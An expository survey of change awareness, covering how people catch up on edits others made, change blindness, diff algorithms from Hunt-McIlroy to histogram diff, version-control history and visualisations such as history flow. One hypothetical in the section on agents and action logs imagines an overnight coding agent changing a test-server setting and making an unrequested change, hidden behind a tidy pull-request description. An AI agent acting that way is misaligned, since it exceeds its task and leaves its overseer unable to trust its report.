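# Change awareness: catching up on work done while you were away

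## What a returning person needs to find out

Change awareness is a person's ability to find out what others have changed in shared work since that person last looked at it. The work may be a report, a drawing, a program or a set of data, all of which researchers call artefacts. People who write or design together rarely do all of it in one room at one time, so they repeatedly return to an artefact that others have changed. Programmers have had tools for comparing two versions of a file since the 1970s. Psychologists, working mostly on other questions, have found why people are so bad at making the same comparison by eye.

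### The Canmore gate

Canmore, a small town in Alberta, Canada, has an office that reviews developers' plans for new subdivisions. The office asks for changes, the developers send back a plan with those changes and perhaps some of their own, and this repeats until the office approves. Tam and Greenberg (2006), in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, describe a case in which the developers had added a gate at the main road entrance to keep outsiders off the grounds. The office did not notice the gate and approved the plan. The oversight was discovered only after the subdivision and its gate had been built.

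The officials were looking at a complex plan with many changes, and the gate was a visually small one. The developers denied slipping it in and said they had told a member of staff. The administration said the key staff had not seen it, and the town council said it would never have approved the gate had it known. These accounts can all be true if one employee heard about the gate but the people who approve the plan never did.

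The gate made the front page of the local newspaper and set the council, the townspeople and the developers against one another. Tam and Greenberg do not name the development, but Best (2004), in *Mountain Town News*, reports on what is almost certainly the same gate, at an enclave of 19 homes. The planning director and the mayor both said publicly that they disliked it. But Best writes that the town apparently could not prevent the gate, since it stood on private property, and that officials had tried to discourage similar requests before. So it is not clear that a more attentive official could have stopped it. The office certainly lost the chance to object while the plan was still under negotiation.

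### Working at the same time and at different times

Tam and Greenberg define change awareness in terms of tracking "asynchronous" changes, meaning changes that people make at different times. They focus on what a person can learn by inspecting the artefact, and leave aside what colleagues tell each other by email or in person.

The related idea of workspace awareness covers people who work at the same time. Gutwin and Greenberg's *Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness* defines it as an up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with a shared workspace. Two people at a whiteboard get this understanding with little effort. Each sees who is drawing, where, and on what, and can often guess the purpose before the line is finished. If one of them leaves for an hour, she misses this information and can see only what is on the board when she returns.

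TeamWave Workplace was a commercial system of virtual rooms, where members of a group could enter at any time and change the documents and small applications on the walls. The software worked the same way whether colleagues were there together or came on different days. Independent evaluators, whose findings Tam and Greenberg report, identified one major usability problem: people could not easily tell whether anything had changed since their last visit, or what had changed. To check, a user had to start the program, log in, go to the room and look around. Many did not check often enough, and those who did still missed changes. This made the rest of the system less useful too. Users grew reluctant to leave anything urgent in a room because they expected others to see it too late, and some used email to announce their changes.

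### The tasks of catching up

Catching up involves five tasks, which people mostly meet in this order:

1. Learn whether anything changed. Tam and Greenberg put this question first and think a tool must answer it with very little effort from the user. TeamWave is the argument for that: if "no" costs as much to obtain as "yes", people stop asking.
2. Find the changes. The Canmore office knew that the plan had changed, since it had asked for changes itself. It failed at this task.
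3. Understand them. Someone adds a circle to a diagram, moves it and types a label. What has happened, at the level a colleague cares about, is that an organisation chart has gained a new employee.
4. Recover the reasons. A reader who knows why a colleague replaced her paragraph may accept a change that she would otherwise reverse. The artefact seldom contains the reason, and some changes are accidents and have none.
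5. Decide what to do: accept the change, object, undo it, ask its author, or adjust one's own work to fit.

People don't always follow this order in practice. Tam and Greenberg sort the details a person may want into six questions (where, who, what, how, when and why), and a manager who distrusts one member of the team may start with "who". But some tasks do depend on others, because nobody can object to a gate they have not found. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) gives a similar sequence for operators who return to a changing situation such as an airspace, but it starts earlier, with preparing for the interruption and then remembering what one was doing.

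### Outcome history and process history

"What changed?" can refer to the outcome history, which is the net difference between the state a person last saw and the present one, or to the process history, which is the sequence of steps that led to the present state. Suppose a grant budget allows 4,000 dollars for travel when Ana leaves on Friday. Ben raises the figure to 6,000 on Saturday, and Carla, who has read the funder's rules, puts it back to 4,000 on Sunday. The outcome history is empty, but the process history has two entries. Ana would learn from them that her colleagues disagreed and that there is a rule she might break on Monday.

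Whether a person wants the outcome or the steps depends on the job. In Tam and Greenberg's examples, a newspaper editor with a reporter's article has no time for the rough drafts and needs only the outcome, while a graphic artist who wants to learn how a colleague produced a visual effect needs the steps. They conclude that software should offer both. They also distinguish process history from a complete record of actions. A process history contains only some of the actions, grouped into steps that make sense together, so a person or program has to select and group them.

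### Why people miss changes they did not see happen

Experiments on change blindness suggest that even careful people would often have missed the gate in the Canmore case. Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change when something hides the moment it happens.

In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) repeatedly alternated a photograph with an altered copy, showing a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds between the two. The changes were large, with an object vanishing, moving or changing colour. Ten observers in each experiment knew that a change was coming and pressed a key when they saw it. They took 4.7 seconds on average to find changes to objects that people tended to mention when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds for objects that nobody mentioned, although those changes covered a somewhat larger area. Some pictures took more than 50 seconds. When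 the experimenters removed the blanks, the average fell to 0.9 seconds and the difference between the two kinds of object disappeared.

The explanation is that a change made in view normally produces a small burst of motion that draws attention to it, but the blank field produces motion signals everywhere at once, which mask the useful one. The observer then has to shift attention from item to item, starting with whatever seems important, and sees a change only in an item they are attending to at the time. People found the change much faster when Rensink and colleagues named the relevant part of the scene beforehand, so poor visibility isn't the cause.

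A person who comes back to a document after a week has had a very long blank, and unlike the laboratory observers, she doesn't see the old version reappear every second. Simons and Rensink (2005), in *Change blindness*, distinguish between perceiving a change as it occurs and inferring a difference by comparing the present scene with long-term memory. The returning person can only do the latter, so the times measured in the laboratory are a poor guide to how long a planner needs with a drawing. Noticing a change probably still depends on attention, which makes small things of marginal interest to the reader easier to miss.

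Simons and Rensink also warn against concluding that people retain nothing of what they saw. Many observers fail to notice a building fading out of a photograph over 12 seconds, but realise it has gone when they see the original picture again. They remembered the building but nothing had prompted them to compare, which is a good reason to show returning readers the old version again. Knowledge of the subject helps too. In one study Simons and Rensink cite, American football experts were better than novices at spotting meaningful changes in football scenes. The Canmore officials were presumably experts in subdivision plans, though, so experts can still miss changes.

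People do not expect to miss changes. Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007), in *Change blindness blindness*, asked 102 students to search a picture for a pair of eyeglasses that was not there. When a student pressed a key to finish, the screen went white for a fifth of a second and the picture returned with one object replaced by another. Only 38% could say what had changed. The share was 65% for pictures with four objects and 9% for pictures with ten. A separate group saw the changes marked with arrows and judged whether they would have noticed such changes unprompted. In that group, 83% expected to succeed on most of the pictures. The arrows may have inflated that figure, since almost any change looks obvious once somebody has pointed to it, but a town council looking at a finished gate is in the same position.

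People seem to judge fairly well what they can find when they search for a change, but to have little idea how much they miss when busy with something else. Students who knew that a change was coming and had to find it identified 78% of the changes, close to the 71% that another group predicted for that task. A plain notice that something has changed is therefore more useful than it looks, because it prompts readers to search. They may still miss changes, especially in an artefact with hundreds of parts, whereas the Kent State pictures had eleven at most. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John also found overconfidence in a more practical task, among students who monitored a simulated airspace for threatening aircraft.

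### Changed since when?

Every statement about change compares the present version with an earlier one, called the baseline. For a returning person, the right baseline is usually the version she last saw, but software often uses a different one.

A returning person needs to find out what has changed since they last looked. Suppose Ana reads a draft on Monday, Ben saves revisions on Tuesday and Thursday, and Ana comes back on Friday. If her program compares the current draft with the previous saved version, it marks only Thursday's edits, and Tuesday's look to her like old text. If it compares the draft with a version older than the one she read, it mixes the new edits with ones she has already seen. The right baseline also depends on the reader. Carla last looked on Wednesday, so she needs to see only Thursday's edits, while Ana needs to see Tuesday's as well.

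Word processors that mark edits as the author types have a version of the same problem. The marks stay until somebody accepts or rejects them, so if Ben accepts everything on Thursday evening, he in effect resets the baseline for Ana as well.

Even "since I last looked" is ambiguous. A program can record when Ana opened the file, but not which pages she read. Tam and Greenberg similarly distinguish the places a person has visited in a workspace from those she has looked at. For an approval, the program could also show changes since the last version the office approved, which may be the comparison an official needs most if she has skimmed several drafts since then.

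### The records that people and programs leave

Most of the help for a returning person comes from a few kinds of record. A version history stores earlier versions in order, usually with the author and time of each, and any of them can serve as a baseline. A diff lists the differences a program finds between two versions, which makes it a form of outcome history. An edit summary is an editor's short note on what they changed or why; programmers call theirs a commit message. A pull request is a set of code changes, with a written description, that someone submits for review before they can be added to the shared program.

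The terms "agent" and "action log" are more recent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, often with nobody watching. An action log is the record of the agent's tool calls, kept by the software around the agent. A process history can be compiled from this log.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent one evening to make a slow web page load faster, and goes home. In the morning she finds a pull request with a tidy description, a diff across thirty files, and an action log with several hundred entries. The diff shows every altered line of code, provided its baseline is the version she left and not one a colleague merged at midnight. It doesn't show that the agent tried and abandoned two other approaches, or that it changed a setting on a test server, which is not among the files compared. Those facts are somewhere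 in the log. The description gives reasons in the agent's wording, but she can't check them against her own memory because she wasn't there. She has to decide whether to merge the work before her first meeting, and one of the thirty files may contain a small change she never asked for.

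## Comparing two versions by machine, from the 1970s

A program that compares two text files finds a one-word change as easily as a rewritten page, so the small size that hid the Canmore gate would not have mattered. But the program has only the two files from which to work out a set of edits that would turn one into the other. There are usually many such sets, and the files don't show which one the editor made.

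### Finding the lines that stayed

The obvious method is to read both files from the top until two lines differ, search ahead for the next place where they agree, and continue from there. *A File Comparison Program* describes how easily this method can match unrelated sections. Suppose a programmer adds a procedure, a self-contained block of code, at the top of a file. The first place where the old and new files agree again may be a few blank lines at the end of the first procedure in each. If the comparison resumes there, it has paired the new procedure with an unrelated old one. The remainder of the new file still has an extra procedure at the top, so the same mistake can repeat to the end of the files.

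*An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* (Hunt and McIlroy, 1976) starts from the lines that have not changed. A subsequence of a file is what remains after removing any of its lines and keeping the rest in order, and a common subsequence is one that both files contain. The longest common subsequence is therefore the largest set of lines that a program can treat as unchanged. Old lines outside it count as deletions and new lines outside it as insertions. Together these form an edit script, a list of changes that turns the old file into the new one. For files of N and M lines with a longest common subsequence of L lines, the shortest script has N + M − 2L edits.

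In Hunt and McIlroy's example, the old file has the lines a b c d e f g and the new one has w a b x y z e. Lines a, b and e appear in both. Their program, diff, prints three instructions: add w at the top, change c d into x y z, and delete f g. A "change" is a deletion and an insertion at the same place, so the three instructions amount to eight line edits, the number the formula gives.

### Four lines and two answers

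In an even smaller case, the lines A B C D become A C B D. The textbook way to find the longest common subsequence is to fill in a table, with the old lines down the side and the new ones across the top. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the lines up to that point. If the two lines that meet in a cell are equal, the cell's value is one more than the number diagonally up and to the left (zero at the edge of the table). If they differ, it is the larger of the numbers above and to the left.

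| Old \ new | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last cell is 3, so the shortest script has 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 edits. But two different subsequences have length 3, and each gives a correct two-edit script. If the program keeps A C D, the script deletes B and inserts it again after C, and a reader concludes that B moved down. If it keeps A B D, the script inserts C after A and deletes the old C, so it looks as if C moved up.

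The editor may instead have deleted both lines and retyped them in the other order, which takes four edits and leaves the same file. Glodny (2025) points out in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* that it is naive to assume a diff shows the one true change, and that a script longer than the minimum often fits the real editing better.

This can matter to a returning reader. Suppose B is "start the pump" and C is "check that the valve is open", and a colleague moved C up because somebody had flooded the basement. A diff that marks B as the line that moved draws attention to the wrong instruction. Working out which line the colleague moved is easy in a file of four lines but takes some work in one of four hundred.

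### From a full table to a few candidates

The table has one cell for every pair of lines, so two files of 3,500 lines need about 12 million cells. That was far too many for the small computers at Bell Laboratories, where McIlroy worked. Hunt and McIlroy's program computes only the cells where the common subsequence gets longer, which are those whose number is larger than both the one above and the one to the left. Only four of the sixteen cells in the table above qualify, the ones where a line is paired with its own copy.

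The program works in five steps:

1. Turn each line into a number short enough to fit in one word of memory, so that comparing two lines means comparing two numbers.
2. Sort the second file's lines by these numbers, which brings identical lines together.
3. Go through the first file in order, look up each line's matches in the second, and keep only the matches that lengthen a common subsequence. Link each one to the match before it.
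4. Follow the links back from the end of the longest chain to recover the subsequence.
5. Compare the paired lines in the original files, because two different lines can produce the same number.

In the worst case this takes slightly more work than the full table. On real files, Hunt and McIlroy found that time and memory grew roughly with the sum of the file lengths. Comparing two 3,500-line files took 15 to 45 seconds of processor time on a PDP-11/45, while an improved version of the table method took about five minutes. The shortcut in step 1 can also make the result slightly less accurate, but in two years users reported only one case where the answer was not the longest subsequence, and it was one line short.

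Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, treated the task as finding a route across a grid, with the old file along one side and the new file along the other. A step along the old file deletes a line, and a step along the new file inserts one. Where the two lines are equal, the route can take a diagonal step, which doesn't count as an edit. The shortest edit script is the route from corner to corner with the fewest insertions and deletions. Myers's algorithm follows the diagonals from the start as far as they go, finds the furthest points it can reach with one edit, then with two, and so on until a route reaches the far corner.

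The running time is at most proportional to N × D, where N is now the combined length of the files and D is the number of edits in the shortest script. For two files of 1,000 lines that differ by ten edits, the full table has a million cells, while N × D is 20,000. Myers showed that under a simple random model of the files, the expected time is lower, proportional to N + D². The method is fast when the versions are similar, as they usually are when somebody checks what changed since last week. Myers reported that it usually ran two to four times faster than the Unix program then in use, though the older method was better for files with nothing in common.

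When followed by hand, Myers's published procedure turns A B C D into A C B D by deleting B and reinserting it after C. It breaks ties by putting deletions before insertions, according to *The Myers diff algorithm* (2017), a programmer's explanation of the method. The output would be the same if the editor had moved C ahead of B.

The algorithm is still the default in Git, the version control system that over 90% of developers use, though Git takes some shortcuts for very large comparisons. *Increasing the Precision of IR Mapping for Incremental Data Flow Analysis* (2026) describes a new program-analysis tool that also uses the algorithm for its first stage.

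### What the first version histories kept

The Source Code Control System (SCCS), which Bell Laboratories began developing in late 1972, kept every version that a programmer checked in, so earlier versions remained available for comparison. Rochkind (1975), in *The Source Code Control System*, observed that when a program goes wrong, an experienced programmer first asks "What changed?", but often gets the answer only after finding the bug.

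SCCS stored each set of changes, usually from one editing session, as a "delta" made up of inserted and deleted lines. It interleaved all the deltas for a piece of code in one file, with markers showing which delta had added or removed each line. To rebuild any version, the system read through the file once and kept the lines belonging to that version. At one project with about 100 programmers and 2,964 such files, keeping the whole history took only 37% more space than keeping the latest versions alone.

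Tichy (1985), in *RCS*, presented a successor, the Revision Control System, which reversed the order. RCS stored the newest version whole, along with instructions for working backwards to each earlier one. In the section *The RCS Revision Tree*, Tichy justifies this with usage figures showing that people wanted the latest version in 95% of retrievals.

Both systems worked in whole lines. If someone changed one character, the stored difference was the deletion of the old line and the insertion of a new one. If someone moved a block, SCCS recorded the deletion of the block from one place and the insertion of an identical block in another. Rochkind admitted that "information is lost" this way, but said experience had shown that the lost information was not essential, since the system could still reproduce every version exactly. That is a fair defence of a storage format, but it is less convincing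 for a person reading the differences, who has to notice that the two blocks are the same.

Along with the text, SCCS recorded who made each change and when, to the nearest second, and required the programmer to type a reason. It printed these details whenever somebody retrieved the file, so a returning programmer would see her colleagues' notes without asking. RCS kept much the same information, plus a status such as "experimental" or "released".

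Neither list records what people have read. The histories show that Ben checked in version 1.4 on Tuesday, but not that Ana had last read version 1.2. SCCS did accept a cutoff date, so a programmer who had left at the end of February could rebuild the code as it stood then and compare it with the current version. The rebuilt code was the right baseline if she remembered the date and had read everything up to it.

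Git instead stores a snapshot of the whole project with each commit, along with the author, time and message, and works out the differences only when somebody asks for them. It also guesses which files were renamed, by comparing the contents of the files that changed and reporting a rename if two are similar enough.

### Choosing better lines to match

A shortest edit script can be hard to read. Programs contain many lines that carry little meaning, such as blank lines and closing braces, and Myers's algorithm will match any of them if that saves an edit. When a programmer replaces one function with another, the diff may treat a brace in the middle as unchanged and interleave the old and new code around it.

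Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, devised a remedy called patience diff. It first finds the longest common subsequence of the lines that occur exactly once in each file, then repeats the process in the gaps between the matched lines. Where a gap has no unique lines, Git falls back on Myers's algorithm. Histogram diff, which Shawn Pearce wrote and Git adopted in 2011, looks for a run of consecutive lines that both files share, favouring long runs and runs that contain rare lines. It splits the files at that run and repeats on either side. Glodny reconstructed the method from Git's source code and found that it doesn't compute a longest common subsequence and works quite differently from patience diff, although many descriptions present it as an extension of that algorithm.

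Neither method settles the A B C D case. All four lines are unique, so patience diff has the same tie to break. Both methods can also produce very bad diffs. Glodny shows that moving a single line from the top of a file to the bottom can make histogram diff mark everything in between as changed. Comparing the same two files in the opposite direction gives a diff of two lines.

In *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019) compared the Myers and histogram algorithms on every modified file in the main history of 14 open-source Java projects, ignoring changes in spacing. Depending on the project, the two gave different counts of added or deleted lines in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits and marked different lines in 2.8% to 13.9%. In ten other projects, Nugroho and colleagues used each algorithm to trace bugs back to the changes that introduced them. The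 two identified different suspect lines in 6.0% to 13.3% of bug-fixing commits.

Two of the researchers then manually checked 377 of the files on which the algorithms disagreed. They judged whether each diff avoided marking unmodified lines as changed and whether it grouped related changes sensibly.

| Kind of change | Files | Histogram better | Myers better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
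| Program code | 243 | 62.6% | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| Comments and other text | 134 | 13.4% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The two algorithms give identical output on most files, so the result does not mean that histogram is better 63% of the time. The judges also had to guess what the original programmers had done, and nobody tested whether readers understood one kind of diff faster than the other. Histogram still looks like the better default for code, but there is no evidence here for either algorithm on prose.

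Glodny's measurements, on 163,974 file comparisons from the history of Git itself, suggest that making diffs more readable adds very little to their length or running time. Histogram diffs were longer than the minimum in 1.73% of cases, patience diffs in 1.56% and Myers diffs, because of Git's shortcuts, in 1.54%. These longer diffs exceeded the minimum by about 5% on average, and all the algorithms typically finished in around a tenth of a millisecond.

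For prose, changing the unit of comparison helps more. Git can compare words instead of lines, using the same algorithms. If a writer keeps each paragraph on one long line and a colleague changes the travel budget from 4,000 dollars to 6,000, a line diff shows the whole paragraph as replaced, while a word diff shows only the changed figure. Designers of shared editors later took up the question of how to mark such differences on the page.

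### Moves, copies and renames

A programmer who wraps three lines in a condition thinks of it as one edit. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in the Python project Black, where Git showed four deleted lines followed by thirteen added ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues interpret the change as the developer moving a three-line block into a condition and copying the same block into a second condition.

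Another way to capture edits like this is to compare the structure of the code. A parser turns each version into a syntax tree, in which a file contains functions, a function contains statements, and so on down to single names. GumTree, which Falleri and colleagues published in 2014, is the best-known tool of this kind. As Lu and colleagues describe it, GumTree works from the top of the trees down to find identical branches, then from the bottom up to match the remaining nodes. It uses the matches to produce an edit script, for which *CODESTRUCT* (2026) lists four operations: insert, delete, update and move. A renamed function can appear as one updated name, and a relocated function as one move. *On the Correctness of Software Merge* (2026) uses nearly the same operations to combine two programmers' edits to one Java file.

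But whether a tool reports a rename depends on how it matches the parts of the two versions. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), on how AI coding agents restructure programs, identifies each function by its type, name and signature, so when an agent renames the function "sum" to "total", the comparison shows one function deleted and another added. Lu and colleagues also cite work showing that even the best tree-matching algorithms make many wrong matches. Each programming language also needs its own parser, which has to be updated as the language changes. The need for these parsers is probably the main reason most programmers still read line diffs.

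BDiff, Lu and colleagues' own tool, compares files as plain text and looks for moved and copied blocks. It starts from Git's diff, lists every plausible pairing of old and new lines and blocks, and picks the combination that gives the shortest edit script. On 2,997 real changes in Python, Java and XML files, its scripts were on average at least 28% shorter than those of the other text-based tools. Where the true edits were known, it identified 95.3% of them and got the whole script right in 82.4% of cases.

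Even so, BDiff would not report a move in the A B C D example. It ignores moves of a single line because short lines recur so often that many apparent moves are coincidences. If the four letters stood for functions, a tree comparison could report one move instead of a deletion and an insertion. But it would still have to report either B or C as the function that moved, with no more basis for the choice than Myers's algorithm has.

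### Sorting a mixed change into its parts

Commits that mix several jobs often give a returning reader more trouble than single edits do. For example, someone might fix a bug, tidy the spacing in nearby files, rename a function and save it all together. Researchers call such a commit "tangled". *Atomizer* (2026) cites studies that put the share of tangled commits at 11% to 40%, and *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) reports that over 90% of them contain three concerns or fewer. Programmers also sometimes spread a single reorganisation of code over several commits, which *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) examines.

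There is some evidence that sorting a tangled change into separate groups of related edits helps people review it. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which participants answered review questions more accurately when they saw a change sorted this way.

Older tools group edits by their connections in the code, such as when one edited function calls another. *Atomizer* objects that connected edits can serve unrelated purposes. Edits can also belong together without being connected. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of spacing fixes in two files, which are plainly one job, but older tools either leave them out or attach them to whatever is nearby. Recent tools therefore use language models to group edits by apparent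 purpose.

Jiang and colleagues built one such tool, RucTangle, for the large patches that coding agents produce. An AI agent sorts the edits by purpose, writes a message for each group and proposes an order. The software applies the groups one at a time and checks that the project's tests can still load after each. If they can't, it tries another order, then has the agent regroup the edits, and finally merges neighbouring groups until the check passes. On 131 patches written by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, the tests could load at every step of every history. With four other methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the histories contained at least one version where the tests couldn't load.

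The researchers also asked two other AI models to repair 453 patches that had broken something. With RucTangle's sorted history, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. Some of that gain may come from an extra hint, since RucTangle also tested the sorted steps to find the one that had probably caused the fault. In one attempt, a misleading commit message led a model to repeatedly reconsider a correct repair. The experiment had no human readers, so it is weak evidence of how much a sorted history would help a person.

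RucTangle takes the project before the patch and the finished patch, and produces an ordered series of commits, each with a message. These commits explain the outcome, but readers could mistake them for a record of the work. The agent that wrote the patch may have made the edits in another order or gone back and forth between them.

### What two versions cannot contain

A better algorithm won't fix this, because any program that compares only the starting and final files must give the same output for two pieces of work that share those files, however different the work was.

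A comparison most clearly misses changes that were later undone, as when Ben raised the travel budget and Carla put it back. It also doesn't show the order of changes, such as whether Carla corrected a figure before or after Ben based an argument on it. That order may determine whether anyone needs to check the argument again.

Intermediate versions recover some of this. *Your Wish Is My Commit* compares the versions turn by turn because line counts cannot show whether deleted code later comes back, or whether an agent keeps editing the same function. SCCS let a programmer cancel a mistaken delta by adding a later one that excluded it, which left the mistake on record for others to find. But anything a person or an agent tried and undid between two saves is in neither version.

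The reason for a change is usually missing as well, so readers must infer it from the edits or look for a note. SCCS required such notes. Rochkind hoped for entries like "Trouble Report 5576; change SUM header", but some programmers typed "Another bug".

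## Marks, overviews and playback in shared documents, 1992 to 2010

The notes that SCCS required took up a programmer's time and mostly helped somebody else. In 1992, Dourish and Bellotti's *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* made the same complaint about any system that relies on people to report their own work, such as the edit log in RCS or the built-in email of Quilt, a program for writing in groups. The person writing the report also has to guess what will be relevant to her colleagues, and she decides when they receive it, which may not be when they need it.

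Dourish and Bellotti preferred what they called shared feedback. The software collects information about people's work as they do it and displays it in the workspace, where colleagues can look at it when they want to. Their evidence came from groups of three designers using ShrEdit, an editor that let several people type in one document at once. Each group spent 90 minutes designing an unstaffed post office, with its members in separate rooms linked by audio or video. In recordings of four groups, the designers moved easily between working alone and together, without assigned roles or written reports. One designer noticed a colleague's claim that there would be no salaries to pay and pointed out that there would still be some, but fewer.

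But the designers also talked a great deal, often to announce what they were doing, and rarely used the commands for finding a colleague's place in the text. Much of what they knew about each other's work therefore came from speech, which someone returning the next day would have missed. For people who work at different times, Dourish and Bellotti suggested building on change bars, the marks that some editors put in the margin beside altered lines. The marks could also show who made a change and what kind of change it was, and could differ from reader to reader. The ShrEdit study didn't test this proposal.

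The main objection is that information collected this way rarely includes reasons. In *Flexible Diff-ing In A Collaborative Writing System*, Neuwirth, Chandhok and colleagues (1992) identified understanding why a co-author had changed something as a principal difficulty of writing together. They cite Cross's study of eight people producing a two-page annual report for an insurance company, in which unexplained changes caused considerable frustration. A secretary acting as editor cut "crises that could not be overcome" to "crises", believing that no crisis can be overcome. A program can easily find the deleted words, but a person has to record the reason for deleting them. If the writer attaches a note to the change, colleagues can read it when they need it, though she still has to write the note and guess which changes need explaining.

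### Marks on the page

Flexible Diff, built by Neuwirth and colleagues, shows a text in four parallel columns: the original, the revision, a comparison with insertions and deletions marked, and notes. The columns line up, so each note appears beside the change it concerns. In the group's own use, reviewers added notes only to the changes they wanted to explain or discuss.

Readers can also have the program ignore small changes. They choose a unit, such as the sentence, and a threshold, such as 70%. If at least 70% of a sentence is the same in both versions, the program doesn't report the difference. Neuwirth and colleagues argue that reading for meaning and inspecting changes compete for attention. A co-author with a new draft may only want to know whether any hard-won sentences have gone, whereas a lawyer checking a contract needs to see every change, which requires a threshold of 100%.

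The threshold measures how much of the text changed, so it can hide a small change that matters a lot. Suppose a document says "The grant allows 4,000 dollars for travel to two conferences." If Ben changes the figure to 6,000, nine of the ten words stay the same, and a 70% threshold hides the edit. The Canmore gate was a small change of this sort. Neuwirth and colleagues acknowledge that any setting below 100% leaves readers to find the remaining changes themselves, and they were experimenting with faint marks to show that the program had left something out.

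Other settings control how precisely the program marks the changes it reports. When "quick brown fox" becomes "slow brown dog", an exact comparison marks only the replacements of "quick" and "fox". A coarser one strikes out the whole phrase and inserts the new one, which is inaccurate, but many readers found it easier to follow. The program also reports a move when it finds a long enough passage deleted in one place and inserted in another.

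There is little evidence that all this helps. The users were the developers, their collaborators and some first-year students in a writing course. Neuwirth and colleagues quote a reviewer who, thinking aloud, says the author "didn't actually change anything" and then notices that he changed a little. They take this as a sign that people understand changes quickly in this layout, but it could equally be a sign that readers can easily overlook a change, even in a display designed to show it. The researchers don't claim to have found the best settings.

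Word processors took a simpler approach. As Tam and Greenberg describe it, Microsoft Word marks edits while the author types, showing new text in a contrasting colour and deleted text crossed out, and can put notes about the changes in the margin. Because Word records edits as they happen, it doesn't have to work them out by comparing two files, as a diff program does. If a colleague cuts "check that the valve is open" and pastes it above "start the pump", Word marks the instruction he moved, whereas a diff might have marked the other one.

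But edits made while tracking is off look like old text, so a reader who doesn't trust the other side, as in a contract negotiation, still has to compare the two files.

### Overviews of long documents and long histories

Marks in the text help only with the part on the screen. A reader may have to scroll through all of a forty-page report to find one altered figure. In 1992, Hill and colleagues proposed a remedy called edit wear, which puts marks in the scroll bar to show where people have edited repeatedly. Read wear does the same for the parts people have read.

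Edit wear shows where people edited a document, but not what they changed. It also adds up edits over time, so a returning reader may barely see a single edit made yesterday, while a paragraph that three people kept rewriting last spring has the heaviest marks.

There is better evidence for marks that show a reader's own visits. *Revisiting read wear* (2009) analysed 120 days of activity logs from Word and Adobe Reader and found that people often return to parts of a document they have already visited. Two controlled experiments then showed that marks in the scroll bar helped people get back to those parts faster. This result may not carry over to edit wear, because finding a place again is easier than noticing what somebody else did there.

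For programs spread over many files, *Seesoft* (Eick, Steffen and Sumner, 1992) drew each file as a column and each line of code as a thin coloured row, to show up to 50,000 lines at once. One colouring used dates from the version control system to show the most recently changed lines in red and the least recently changed in blue. A programmer back from leave could see immediately if most of the red was in two files. She would have to look elsewhere to find out what the changes were, and lines that a colleague had deleted presumably had no row to colour. The colours also depended on the age of the code rather than her last visit, so in a quiet month the reddest lines might be ones she had already read.

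Wikipedia posed a different problem because a single article could have hundreds of versions. The one on Microsoft had 198 by August 2003. The site's comparison page showed two versions at a time, and it could mark a two-page paragraph as deleted when one comma had changed. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) described a way to draw an article's whole history in one picture.

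History flow draws each version as a vertical line whose length is proportional to the amount of text, and colours each stretch by who first wrote it. It shades the space between neighbouring lines wherever a passage survived from one version to the next, so insertions and deletions show up as gaps.

The history flow picture shows disputes that a comparison of two versions would miss. On the page about chocolate, two users disagreed about whether a type of chocolate sculpture called "coulage" existed. They added and removed the paragraph about it over 12 consecutive versions, which appear as a zigzag in the picture, until the paragraph disappeared for good.

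The spacing of the lines makes a large difference, though. When the versions are spaced equally, the article on abortion has black gaps where people deleted almost everything, but these vanish when the versions are spaced by date, because other users restored the text so quickly. Viégas and colleagues counted 3,574 mass deletions across Wikipedia, some of them apparently well meant. Half lasted less than about three minutes, but the mean was 7.7 days, so a few must have lasted a very long time. Someone who wants to know the current state of the article can ignore the short deletions, but an editor deciding whether to protect the page from vandals needs to know about them.

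History flow shows details less well. It matches text sentence by sentence, so adding a comma looks like replacing a whole sentence. To read the words, a user has to point at a spot in the picture and look at a side panel. Viégas and colleagues tested it by examining more than 70 page histories themselves and checking some of the patterns against statistics for all of Wikipedia. This is decent evidence about vandalism on the site, but they didn't test whether such a picture would help an ordinary editor catch up faster.

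### Watching one version turn into the next

In the change-blindness experiments, people found changes in about a second when nothing masked the motion. *Using Text Animated Transitions to Support Navigation in Document Histories* (Chevalier, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2010) describes Diffamation, a program that in effect restores some of that motion for readers. It merges two versions of a text and animates the difference. Deleted words shrink to nothing, new words grow into place, and the rest of the text slides to make room. A word pushed off the end of a line slides out at one edge of the page and re-enters at the other, on the next line. The program colours insertions and deletions while they happen, and the transition takes at most half a second.

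Chevalier and colleagues animated all the edits between two versions at once, partly to save time and partly because nobody knows the real order of the edits, so any sequence could mislead. They also left out moves to keep the animation simple, so a relocated sentence shrinks in one place and grows in another.

In the experiment, 16 people followed one sentence through five successive revisions of a Wikipedia article and pressed a key whenever the sentence had changed. They repeated this for many articles, using four displays in turn, and made 4,608 comparisons in total.

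| Display | Mean time | Wrong answers | Times people went back to check, per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation with coloured changes | 1.6 s | 1.5% | 0.14 |
| Coloured changes only | 2.2 s | 1.6% | 0.22 |
| Animation only | 2.2 s | 3.2% | 0.37 |
| Neither | 4.3 s | 2.8% | 0.82 |

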